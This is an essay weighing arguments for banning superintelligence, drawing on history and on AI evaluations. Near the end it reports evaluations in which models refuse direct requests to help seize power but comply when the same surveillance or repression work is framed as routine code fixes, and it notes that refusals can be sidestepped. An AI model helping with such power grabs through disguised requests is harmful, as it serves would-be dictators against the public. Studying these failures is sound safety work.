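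A ban on superintelligence wouldn't keep the future open forever. If a society has some fixed chance each year of settling into a permanent state, it will eventually do so. At 0.1% a year, the chance is 63% within 1,000 years. A ban could only affect when this happens and how much people have thought about it by then.

Lock-in also depends on the kind of alignment. A machine that is corrigible to lawful institutions helps keep things reversible for as long as those institutions work. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. That is a good answer to the fear of lock-in if whoever controls the machines chooses it over something more selfish. But lock-in doesn't require superintelligence. The paper assumes only roughly human-level AI, so a ban on superintelligence alone would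 leave much of the technology for lock-in legal.

### Whether present values deserve to last

If somebody had locked in the prevailing values of 1700, slavery would still be legal in much of the world. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, observe that most people since the invention of farming have lived amid some evil of this kind, and that often even the victims didn't see that it was wrong. They think factory farming is a present-day example, because tens of billions of animals a year live in misery. If the operator of an aligned superintelligence wanted cheaper chicken, the system would provide it, and might grow the meat without animals, but only if that cost less.

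Moorhouse and MacAskill then imagine a future that is hard to object to, with a hundred billion happy people free to live more or less as they like, no wars, and very little suffering among animals or machines. They argue that even this world could contain a serious moral error. If some AIs are conscious, people who own them as software might give them far worse lives than they could have had. But if AIs had full rights, including the vote, they might multiply so fast that they soon outvoted everyone else.

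It isn't clear how many people there should be. Ten billion people with 100 units of wellbeing each have 1 trillion units in total, while a trillion people with 5 units each have 5 trillion. If total wellbeing is what matters, the larger population is five times better. But some philosophers think a life adds value only if its wellbeing exceeds a critical level, and subtracts value if it falls below. If that level is 10, the smaller population scores 900 billion and the larger one scores minus 5 trillion, which is worse than having nobody at all. An operator-aligned AI would create whichever population its operator asked for.

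Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating the value of the future as a product of many factors. If there are ten factors and society scores 90% on each, it achieves 0.9^10, or about 35%, of what it could have. If the value is a sum instead, it achieves 90%. They accept that, on their view, a 60% chance of a nearly perfect future and a 40% chance of extinction would be better than many guaranteed futures that seem wonderful. Most people would refuse that bet. Anyone who does has a reason to doubt that the subtler errors would be so terrible, but the case of factory farming doesn't depend on this view.

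A value-aligned superintelligence has good values by definition, so it would avoid moral error if anyone knew how to specify those values. But the people who train it are as likely as anyone else to share the blind spots of their time. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, MacAskill said that a handful of AI companies are deciding how much discretion AI decision makers will have. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that the decision might even be made by a handful of people inside those companies.

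### The case for waiting

MacAskill and fellow philosopher Toby Ord have proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would make itself safe from catastrophe and then take its time working out what a good future would be. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill treats this as one version of a broader aim, which he calls viatopia. A viatopia is a society that hasn't chosen a particular future but is well placed to reach an excellent one, because it is rich and safe, debates well and has kept many options open. He prefers this to designing a utopia because most of the utopias of earlier generations look dreadful to us.

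If people are about to make a change that will last a million years, waiting a century uses up 0.01% of that time. Waiting would be worthwhile if it made the remaining years more than about 0.01% better on average. But this assumes a good year in the distant future matters as much as a good year now, and someone with a fatal illness might reasonably disagree.

People may also waste the time gained by a delay. Britain didn't pass a law to abolish slavery in most of its empire until 1833, 145 years after a group of Quakers in Pennsylvania signed a protest against it. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Those 14 or so years might be enough to write some good laws but probably not to resolve the open questions in moral philosophy, and factory farming would continue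 in the meantime.

MacAskill doesn't treat a ban as the obvious conclusion. In *Viatopia* he leaves open whether to speed AI up to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. The remedies in his *Better Futures* essays include slowing the rapid growth in AI capabilities and making commitments explicitly temporary. A temporary commitment suits the argument from moral error particularly well, because people who can't trust their own values today shouldn't be too sure of a permanent ban either. Aligned AI might help them think, but MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* that people can't always leave such challenges to future AI.

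### A good future that people might not want

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter asked whether we should automate all jobs, including the fulfilling ones, build minds that might eventually replace us, risk losing control of our civilisation, and let machines flood us with propaganda. It said that unelected technology leaders must not make these decisions. Solving alignment would address much of the worry about losing control, but it would also make it easier to automate every job, because employers could rely on the machines.

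Anthony Aguirre also complained that nobody has asked humanity. Hardin reported that Aguirre went on to say his institute had asked, and that people think it's "unacceptable". But the institute had polled Americans, who make up about 4% of humanity.

Some people would object to a world that no longer needed human work or judgement, even if it made them rich. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* is about safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII condemned treating industrial workers as mere tools for making money (Vatican, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). Catholic teaching has long held that work is more than a source of income, and John Paul II wrote in 1981 that people fulfil themselves through it. If he was right, a generous basic income would not fully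 make up for the loss of work.

In his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, Nick Bostrom points out that machines could make much of our leisure pointless too. People have less reason to go to the gym if a drug keeps them fit, or to study if a device can put the knowledge in their heads, and a robot might even be a better parent than a human. But he thinks people could still enjoy themselves, have rich experiences, play games and set themselves challenges, and that some traditions might require humans to keep them up.

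Bostrom may well be right that this would be a good life, since many retired people are happy and many jobs are dull. But the argument from consent doesn't require the new world to be bad. A surgeon wrongs a patient by operating after the patient has refused, even if the operation succeeds.

### Why alignment can't supply consent

Even if engineers made a superintelligent machine behave as intended, that would not mean people had agreed to the change it would bring.

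An operator-aligned superintelligence has only its operator's permission. A value-aligned one might hold a referendum before changing anything, but its makers would already have created something that could ignore the result or persuade voters to choose whichever answer it thought best. MacAskill points out in *Persistent Path-Dependence* that after AGI a regime could design its future subjects to endorse it. Approval after the change would then prove very little, so anyone who wants real consent has to ask for it beforehand.

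A system that accepts correction from lawful institutions comes closest to solving the problem of consent, since voters have some say over those institutions. But if American courts oversaw the system, a farmer in Kenya would live with the results without having had a vote.

The consent argument therefore survives every sense of solved alignment. It still faces objections that have nothing to do with alignment.

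One objection to the consent argument is that nobody held a referendum on electricity, the car or the internet, so it isn't obvious why superintelligence should need one. The best reply is that societies usually give or refuse consent to an invention after it appears, by buying it, regulating it or banning it, as governments eventually did with leaded petrol. This works only if people can still refuse later, so the consent argument is much stronger if lock-in is a real danger than if people could easily reverse the change.

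Elected governments may also have consented on their citizens' behalf. American voters chose a president who wants to encourage superintelligence, but they were also voting on prices, immigration and much else, so it is hard to say what they have agreed to. Elections are a poor way to find out what people think about any one issue, but they are still better than leaving the decision to a company's board.

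A ban would also bind people who never agreed to it. About 60 million people die every year, and some people who expect to die soon would gladly accept a risky superintelligence that might cure them. Bostrom's 2026 working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers the interests of people alive today, and Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) describes it as a case for "cautious acceleration". Supporters of a ban can say that a legislature can repeal it, but repeal won't help anyone who has died in the meantime.

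Campaigners have no more authority over humanity than companies do. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) accuses MacAskill and his movement of claiming the right to act as humanity's legislators without anyone's consent. The accusation would be just as fair against anyone who wanted to impose a permanent ban because they were sure it was good for us, but it is less fair against someone who wants to stop developing superintelligence until the public has decided.

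### Who would have to agree

Unanimous consent would be impossible to get. Even if only one person in a million objected, more than 8,000 people would veto the change. A simple majority of the world's population would be easier to obtain, but it would let 51% of people permanently change the lives of the other 49%. If each country had one vote, Tuvalu would count for as much as India, and dictators would vote on behalf of people they had never consulted. Future generations, who have the most at stake, can't vote under any rule.

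The default matters as much as the voting rule. Suppose 60% of humanity wants superintelligence and any decision requires a two-thirds majority. Nobody builds it if building requires that majority, but somebody probably does if banning requires it. Many constitutions are harder to amend than ordinary laws are to pass, because amendments tend to last. The same reasoning favours requiring the larger majority for building superintelligence, though it is weaker if a great many people would die because of the delay.

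So the argument supports a ban on development that lasts until people have agreed to lift it, with a rule written in advance for deciding whether they have. The *Statement on Superintelligence* roughly fits this description because it demands strong public buy-in, but it doesn't include such a rule. Sanders and Casar's permanent ban fits less well because it would make the decision for the public, though a later Congress could repeal it. Lifting either ban would need an international decision, since national legislatures represent only their own citizens.

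MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, suggests that, as a first step, the United States pause frontier development for a month and call a global convention when AI passes a threshold defined by technical tests and confirmed by a panel of experts. This would give other countries a say before the most important decisions, which is more than any company has offered them. But a month isn't long. The convention that wrote the American constitution sat for almost four months on behalf of about four million people, and the states still had to ratify the result.

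## What earlier technologies and political history show

Nobody can test the four arguments directly, because nobody has built a superintelligence. But they rely on assumptions about people and governments, and there is plenty of evidence about those. One country has had a monopoly on a highly destructive new weapon. Plotters have tried to seize power hundreds of times, rulers have relied on oil revenue instead of their citizens' work, and governments have promised not to build things they could have built.

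### Four years with the only atomic bombs

The American nuclear monopoly lasted from the first test on 16 July 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. In that time the United States did not take over the world, or even get the Soviet army out of Eastern Europe. People who doubt that a lead in superintelligence would let one country rule the rest can cite this as evidence.

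However, the monopoly was less impressive than it sounds. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a study of Soviet conduct in these years, puts the American arsenal at 2 warheads in 1945, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 bombers could carry them, and they had to fly from bases abroad. Thirty-nine people needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and the Air Force could ready only two per day, so readying the 1948 arsenal would have taken 25 days. When General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force late that year, he ordered a practice attack in which half of the 303 runs missed by more than 10,100 feet, about three kilometres.

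Atomic bombs also could not replace an army. In March 1949 the Western countries could muster about ten divisions in Europe against some 170 Soviet ones, and American planners thought the Soviets could overrun the continent in about six months. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes the Harmon Report of 1949, which examined a plan to drop atomic bombs on seventy Soviet cities. According to the report, the attack would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry but would not break people's will to fight, and might even strengthen it.

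Some Americans wanted to strike first. In December 1947 a board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini recommended that the country be ready to attack before an enemy could do serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought President Truman should consider the idea, but told him the decision was political and therefore his. Truman kept the bombs under civilian control in peacetime and later wrote, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." In 1950 General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, lost his job after recommending a preventive war in an interview. Gentile finds that preventive war never became official policy, partly because Americans believed their country should never attack first.

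The shortage of bombs is the reason least likely to apply to superintelligence, because its owner could copy it. Unlike a bomb, a superintelligence could also choose targets, run factories and govern conquered territory. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories producing millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. Somebody would have to build the factories first, so physical limits might still delay a conqueror for some years.

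Domestic restraint might not last either. A commenter on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* guesses that Americans would not have accepted killing millions of people when it was clearly not self-defence. But a superintelligence might let a country dominate others without killing many people, which would be easier for the public to accept. The person deciding might also be a company's chief executive, who doesn't have to face voters.

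In one respect, ruling the world would be harder now than when only the United States had nuclear weapons, because a country that led in superintelligence would face nuclear-armed rivals.

The American nuclear monopoly did have some influence. The Soviet Union withdrew its troops from Iran in 1946, dropped its demands on Turkey and gave up seeking an occupation zone in Japan. In June 1948 it blockaded West Berlin by land, but it largely left the American and British airlift alone and ended the blockade the next year without getting what it wanted. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* attributes this caution partly to the bomb, though it concedes there is little direct evidence of what Soviet leaders thought about nuclear weapons when making decisions about Berlin. It quotes the historian David Holloway, who concluded that the monopoly probably made the Soviets more restrained in using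 force but also less willing to compromise, because they feared seeming weak.

These years are also evidence against the fear of preventive war. The Soviet Union had the stronger army in Europe, and the American arsenal was growing from 2 bombs to 170, so in theory it had a reason to attack before things got worse. Instead, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. He was fairly confident that the Americans wouldn't attack suddenly, because they couldn't win with atomic bombs alone, and he could expect to have his own before long. A government whose rival was about to have a superintelligence might not be able to count on being safe from sudden attack or on soon having a superintelligence of its own.

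### How often coups fail

The world's largest registry of coups, the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts, a success rate of 54%. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) introduced another widely used dataset, and later versions also give a success rate of about half. That dataset counts a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, even if they lose it the following week.

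Attempts often fail even though plotters choose when to act. Plotters risk prison or death, so they seldom try unless they think they will win, and plots that never found enough supporters aren't counted as attempts. We need individual cases to learn why attempts fail, because the totals don't record the reasons.

In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist politician, seized Berlin with mutinous troops. Civil servants ignored his orders, workers went on a general strike, and he gave up after four days. When French generals seized Algiers in April 1961, President de Gaulle broadcast an appeal to disobey them. Many conscripts heard it on transistor radios and did as he asked, and the coup collapsed within days. In August 1991 hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev, but elite troops in Moscow refused to storm the Russian parliament.

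People remember these refusals because they worked. In Chile in 1973 the soldiers obeyed, and enough must have obeyed in most other successful coups too.

The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who interviewed people involved in Ghana's coups, argues that most officers join whichever side they expect to win, because they don't want to fight each other. That is why plotters rush to seize the radio station and announce that they are already in charge. If he is right, individual soldiers' consciences threaten a coup less than a shared expectation in the army that it will fail. Obedient machines would follow orders whichever side was winning. A plotter who could rely on them might raise the chance of success from about half to near certainty, and more people would attempt coups if they expected to succeed.

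Conscripted citizens may be no more likely to refuse orders than professional soldiers. Lindvall and Teorell (2018) compared countries' histories of conscription and democracy and found no support for the idea that conscription protects democracies from coups, so the conscripts in Algiers may have been unusual.

Most coups have also happened in countries with weak institutions, so the success rate is a poor guide to what would happen in Washington or London. These datasets are of little use for judging a takeover by a technology company, because Powell and Thyne define a coup as an attempt by the military or other elites within the state.

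### Oil, dictators and Norway

The intelligence curse is an analogy with countries that live off oil. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviewed a large literature and concluded that oil helps dictatorships last. Between 1960 and 2008, no dictatorship with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully became a democracy. He also cites an analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies, which found that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy. Other studies found that oil keeps individual dictators in office longer and reduces press freedom in dictatorships.

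Ross acknowledges that researchers still disagree about how oil does this. Rulers may ignore people whose taxes they don't need, which is the explanation the intelligence curse relies on. But they may also use oil money to buy support or pay the police.

Some researchers doubt that oil causes authoritarianism. Haber and Menaldo (2009), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argue that comparing oil-rich countries with others can mislead because those countries differ in many other ways. They instead followed each country over a long period and found that growing dependence on natural resources did not undermine democracy or make a transition to it less complete.

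Ross replies that several other studies that compare countries with their own past find an effect. He thinks the effect emerged only after the 1970s, in which case a study of much longer periods might miss it. Another objection is that dictators may pump more oil. The evidence suggests the reverse, since oil companies avoid badly governed countries. Rich democracies attract about ten times as much foreign investment in mining per square kilometre as developing countries do. If oil had no political effect, we should expect democracies to produce more of it.

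Norway is the usual counterexample. It has had universal suffrage since 1913, found its first big oilfield in 1969, and now saves much of the revenue in a sovereign wealth fund. Its history is consistent with Ross's main finding that oil keeps dictatorships in place, because Norway was already a democracy when it found the oil. Ross considers the evidence about existing democracies mixed. Some studies find that oil makes them more stable, others find no effect, and a few find that it helps rich democracies with strong institutions and harms weaker ones.

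A country that is already a stable democracy when AI replaces its workers might do as well as Norway has with oil, while people living under a dictatorship would have less reason for hope. But Norway still needed its citizens to work, pay taxes and staff the government while the oil money came in, and they could still go on strike. No oil state has ever been able to do without people altogether, so even the worst oil states may be too mild a comparison.

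### Why governments widened the vote

If governments listen to people because they need them as soldiers and workers, they should have been more willing to grant the vote when they needed people most. This is partly true. Lindvall and Teorell found that conscription made governments more likely to give more men the vote, but only in wartime, when the conscripts were serving. They found no link between conscription and other steps towards democracy.

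Fear of revolution seems to have mattered too. Aidt and Jensen (2014) studied European countries between 1820 and 1938. They couldn't measure a government's fear of revolution directly, so they used revolutionary events in neighbouring countries as a proxy. They found robust evidence that the threat of revolution led governments to extend the vote, and some evidence that war did. An earlier version of the paper, *Workers of the World, Unite!*, found little support for the theory that countries extend the vote as they modernise.

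Workers could frighten a government without starting a revolution. In 1893 a general strike in Belgium pushed parliament to give all men the vote, although richer and better-educated men got extra votes. Automated factories and police would make strikes and revolutions less frightening to governments.

But people have sometimes won the vote without this kind of leverage. New Zealand's women won it in 1893, though nobody was conscripting them and they weren't threatening a revolution. Citizens have also kept the vote after their governments stopped needing mass armies, as in the United States, which ended conscription in 1973, and the many European countries that followed after the Cold War. This is a good reason to doubt that rights disappear as soon as their original cause does. It is weaker evidence about a world with superintelligence, because those governments no longer needed conscripts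 but still depended on people for nearly everything else.

### Promises not to build something

A ban on superintelligence would ask people to give up something they could build, and they have sometimes done this. Scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Dozens of countries have since banned cloning people, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration against it. The declaration is not binding, and the United States has no federal ban. Yet nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a person, although many laboratories have relevant skills. (A company linked to a UFO religion announced a cloned baby in 2002 but never produced any proof.)

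Countries have given up little by not cloning people. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and trying the same with people would risk many miscarriages and sick babies. Few people want a clone, so there isn't much money in it, and armies have no use for one. Cloning shows that a prohibition can last without inspectors when hardly anyone wants to break it. People with a stronger motive can break a similar taboo. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited, despite broad agreement among scientists that nobody should do this yet.

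The scientists who gave up work towards mirror bacteria went further by renouncing something nobody can make yet. Two of them write in Think Global Health that they and 36 colleagues, including two Nobel laureates, published a warning in December 2024, when they thought the technology might be feasible in 10 to 30 years. Some of the group had spent years working towards it. Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage and already existed when experts raised the alarm. Mirror bacteria seem to offer no substantial benefit to anyone, and leading scientists in several countries, including China, agree about the danger.

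Even so, few institutions have acted on the warning. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, participants at a 2025 biotechnology conference signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". A UNESCO committee recommended a worldwide moratorium, but Britain's main research funder only added the subject to its guidance on research that people might misuse. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) reports that scientists have begun early work towards mirror bacteria. According to BBC Science Focus, the UN's scientific advisory board warned in March 2026 that further progress could make mirror life cheaper to create and let more people attempt it.

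It isn't obvious where to draw the line, either. A brief from the same board, published by United Nations University, rates mirror molecules as low risk and mirror organisms that can reproduce as extremely dangerous. But making some of the molecules is a step towards making the organisms. AI poses a similar difficulty, because much of the research that would improve a useful, limited system would also help someone build a superintelligence.

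Superintelligence is much more tempting than a cloned baby or a mirror bacterium, because companies expect large profits from it and armies would want it. Biological weapons are a closer comparison, at least in their military appeal. President Nixon ended the American programme in November 1969, and Britain then proposed a treaty to ban such weapons worldwide. Leitenberg (2014) explains in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the British draft banned research and provided for on-site inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions. Countries signed the resulting Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in 1975.

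At the end of 1971, just before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. The programme came to include 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, some of them run by a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Several factories were ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if the country expected a major war. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the authorities blamed tainted meat.

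Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only when people who worked in it defected. According to University of Maryland (2013), the most important were Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the main institutes and left in 1989, and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, who left in 1992. American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet Union to close the programme on as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991, but it did not stop. Leitenberg says that Gorbachev knew about the programme and repeatedly denied that it existed. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that it existed and promised to abolish it. Russia then spent years obstructing talks on inspections, and in 2014 its three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

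The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention because its military leaders thought the weapons were worth having and because nobody could check. Inspectors would have struggled anyway, since a factory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. The largest data centres are easier to spot, so an AI treaty might be easier to verify. But a superintelligence would be far more useful to an army than anthrax, so governments would have a stronger reason to cheat.

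The treaty survived the Soviet violation partly because nobody used the weapons in a war. Most other countries seem to have kept their promise, and Leitenberg reports that virtually no weapons or expertise spread from the Soviet programme. A ban on superintelligence might not survive one violation on that scale, because a country that secretly built the first superintelligence could use it to stop anyone from enforcing the ban.

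## What experiments with obedient systems show

Past coups and treaties show how people behave, but not how much an obedient machine would help someone who meant harm. Researchers have tested this directly by telling AI models to help with something dangerous and measuring how well they do it. (When a model does something nobody asked for, that is evidence about alignment, which we are taking as solved.)

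### Novices in a biology laboratory

The misuse argument depends on AI being able to make incompetent groups competent. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they tried to teach themselves five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they worked with was harmless. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

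AI made no measurable difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2%), and so did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because the internet group did so much worse than that, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. They later pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have made the novices somewhat less likely to succeed or more than twice as likely, but it probably didn't make them five times as likely.

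Even a small increase in people's ability to cause a catastrophe could matter if many people want to cause one. In the earlier example, 100 hostile groups each had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year, and the world had a 61% chance of getting through 50 years without one. That would fall to 49% if AI multiplied each group's chance by 1.42, and to 27% if AI multiplied it by 2.62.

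This probably exaggerates the danger, because laboratory skill is only part of what an attacker needs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, forecasters would expect a human-caused outbreak to become only twice as likely.

Details of the trial support the view that knowledge isn't the main obstacle. People with AI got further through nearly every procedure, and those who learned to grow cells did so about six days sooner. But the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences, and people who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less. Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

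AI does much better when the work is done on a computer. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, OpenAI's o3 had already beaten 94% of virology experts at troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices with AI did much better than those without it.

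The models in the laboratory trial are now more than a year old, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial of newer ones. Anthropic has, however, given its own judgement of a newer model, Mythos 5. Its *System Card* (2026), published in June, says that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had reached only the lower threshold, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. In September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

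This judgement doesn't contradict the trial, because Hong and colleagues tested students with 2025 models, while Anthropic was describing what a 2026 model could do for people with money and equipment. Aum Shinrikyo was closer to the second group. But Anthropic's statement is weaker evidence than a trial, because the company was judging its own product and didn't compare outbreaks, or even completed weapons, with and without the model.

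Neither result shows a limit to what a superintelligence could do. A system that watched a novice through a camera and corrected each mistake might replace the practical training the students lacked. In the trial, 40% of the people with AI never showed it a picture.

### Attacks on simulated networks

An AI can carry out a cyberattack without a person doing any of the work. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) described telling the Anthropic model to break into a simulated company. The attack took 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimated that a person would need about 20 hours to do it. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

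This was a test of obedience in which no person had to supply the hacking skill. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes AISI as saying that the model "was explicitly directed and given network access to do so".

In May AISI tested a newer version of the same model. It finished the attack simulation in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first simulation in three of ten. With only ten attempts, three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from 26% to 88%, so the newer version may not be much better at the first simulation. Finishing either simulation at all is more impressive, because no model had done so before that spring.

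The networks were small and undefended, and the attacker started with access to them. At three successes in ten, an attacker would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts if nobody responded between them, but somebody at a real company might notice the first failure and shut the attacker out. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* says that Mythos Preview couldn't reliably attack well-protected networks on its own.

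Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.5 does about as well as Mythos on a range of tests, which some people cite as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated its lead. This makes Mythos less remarkable, but it also means that guarding a single model would do less to prevent misuse, since Anthropic's competitor had a similar one within weeks.

Taking over a company's network is also very different from killing most of humanity. The results support the claim that obedient AI can give an unskilled person an expert's abilities, at least for work done entirely on a computer. They don't show whether there is any method such a person could find that would destroy civilisation.

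### Out-arguing champion debaters

AI could also help someone who wants power persuade people to hand it over. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with either a person or an AI, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time, and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about something non-political did. AI moved opinions 4.6 points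 more than the debaters did.

Hackenburg and colleagues then invited the debaters back and let them practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. It lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. An ordinary reply from the AI had 294 words and appeared in under a second, whereas a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54.

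The AI seems to have won by making more claims. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down, and across conditions the number of claims closely predicted how much people changed their views. Whether the claims were true made little difference, and people were very bad at spotting false ones. An AI aligned to an unscrupulous operator would therefore lose little persuasive power by lying.

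In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any of it to the charity Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person, and Claude raised an extra 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders was too small to detect. Four and a half months after the conversations about donations, the researchers couldn't detect any effect on giving from either the AI or the canvassers.

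A politician with a persuasive AI might therefore do best by contacting people the day before an election, or by talking to them every day. Nobody in these experiments talked daily with the same AI for years, as many people now do with their assistants. The participants were also paid for their attention, and they were talking to strangers about a policy rather than deciding whether to accept a dictator. Someone who wanted to use AI to take over a country would have to persuade people who were frightened, busy or already loyal to somebody else.

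It's unclear how much more persuasive a superintelligence would be. Writing faster wouldn't help, because a person already needs more than a minute to read 294 words. The system would have to choose better arguments or know its audience better, and these experiments don't show how much either would help.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI suppliers could gain influence even if everyone had equal access, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. But cheap persuasion might also help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents. Both are reasonable guesses, but the experiments didn't test either of them.

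### Asking for help with a power grab

The coup argument would be weaker if AI refused to take part. In March 2026 the political scientist Andrew Hall, in *The Dictatorship Eval*, gave five models 138 requests, such as to build a surveillance system or track down a company's critics. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%.

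Hall then embedded the same kinds of projects in computer code and asked for routine improvements. All five models complied almost every time, although the code made its purpose obvious. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a database for scoring citizens' loyalty. Opus 4.6 added record-keeping to a program designed to give worse answers to people it identified as critics of the company.

Most of the work in an automated dictatorship would probably look like this. A president could get help with a coup without asking for it openly, by having a thousand officials each request help with a routine task such as a spreadsheet. Hall thinks models should at least be able to recognise what they are building, though he doesn't want them to judge the morality of every program they work on.

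*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, on a broader set of requests. On average, models refused 23.6% of requests to gain power by taking it from someone else. They refused 13.8% of these when the victim was one person and 41.3% when it was a whole society. The most cautious model refused about 35% of all power-related requests, and the least cautious about 1%.

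These numbers are hard to interpret because many of the requests were for things people may legally do, such as getting a licence that a competitor holds. A model that refused all of them would be useless to ambitious people. Martorell and colleagues also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and the models might have refused more often with it on. But a 41.3% refusal rate is far below the 99.2% that copies of one model would need, in the earlier example, to protect as well as 95 independent human helpers.

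Even a perfect score on Hall's test wouldn't show that a model was reliable enough, because a model with a 2% chance of complying with each request would still have about a 6% chance of refusing all 138.

Martorell and colleagues also found that models refuse power-related requests more often when the user claims to be another AI. This might offer a little protection in a government where AIs give each other most of their instructions, but a plotter could get around it by telling those AIs not to say they are AIs.

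Refusals can also protect a dictatorship. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave ten models political requests that were identical except for the country involved. Models from Chinese developers were much more likely to refuse when the country was China. They were also more reluctant to help people organise than to help them express an opinion, even when people wanted to organise peacefully in support of the government. Liu and colleagues can't show that Chinese regulation caused this, because the models differ in many other ways. But the pattern matches the Chinese government's own censorship, which targets organising because any large group that can organise might later turn against the government.

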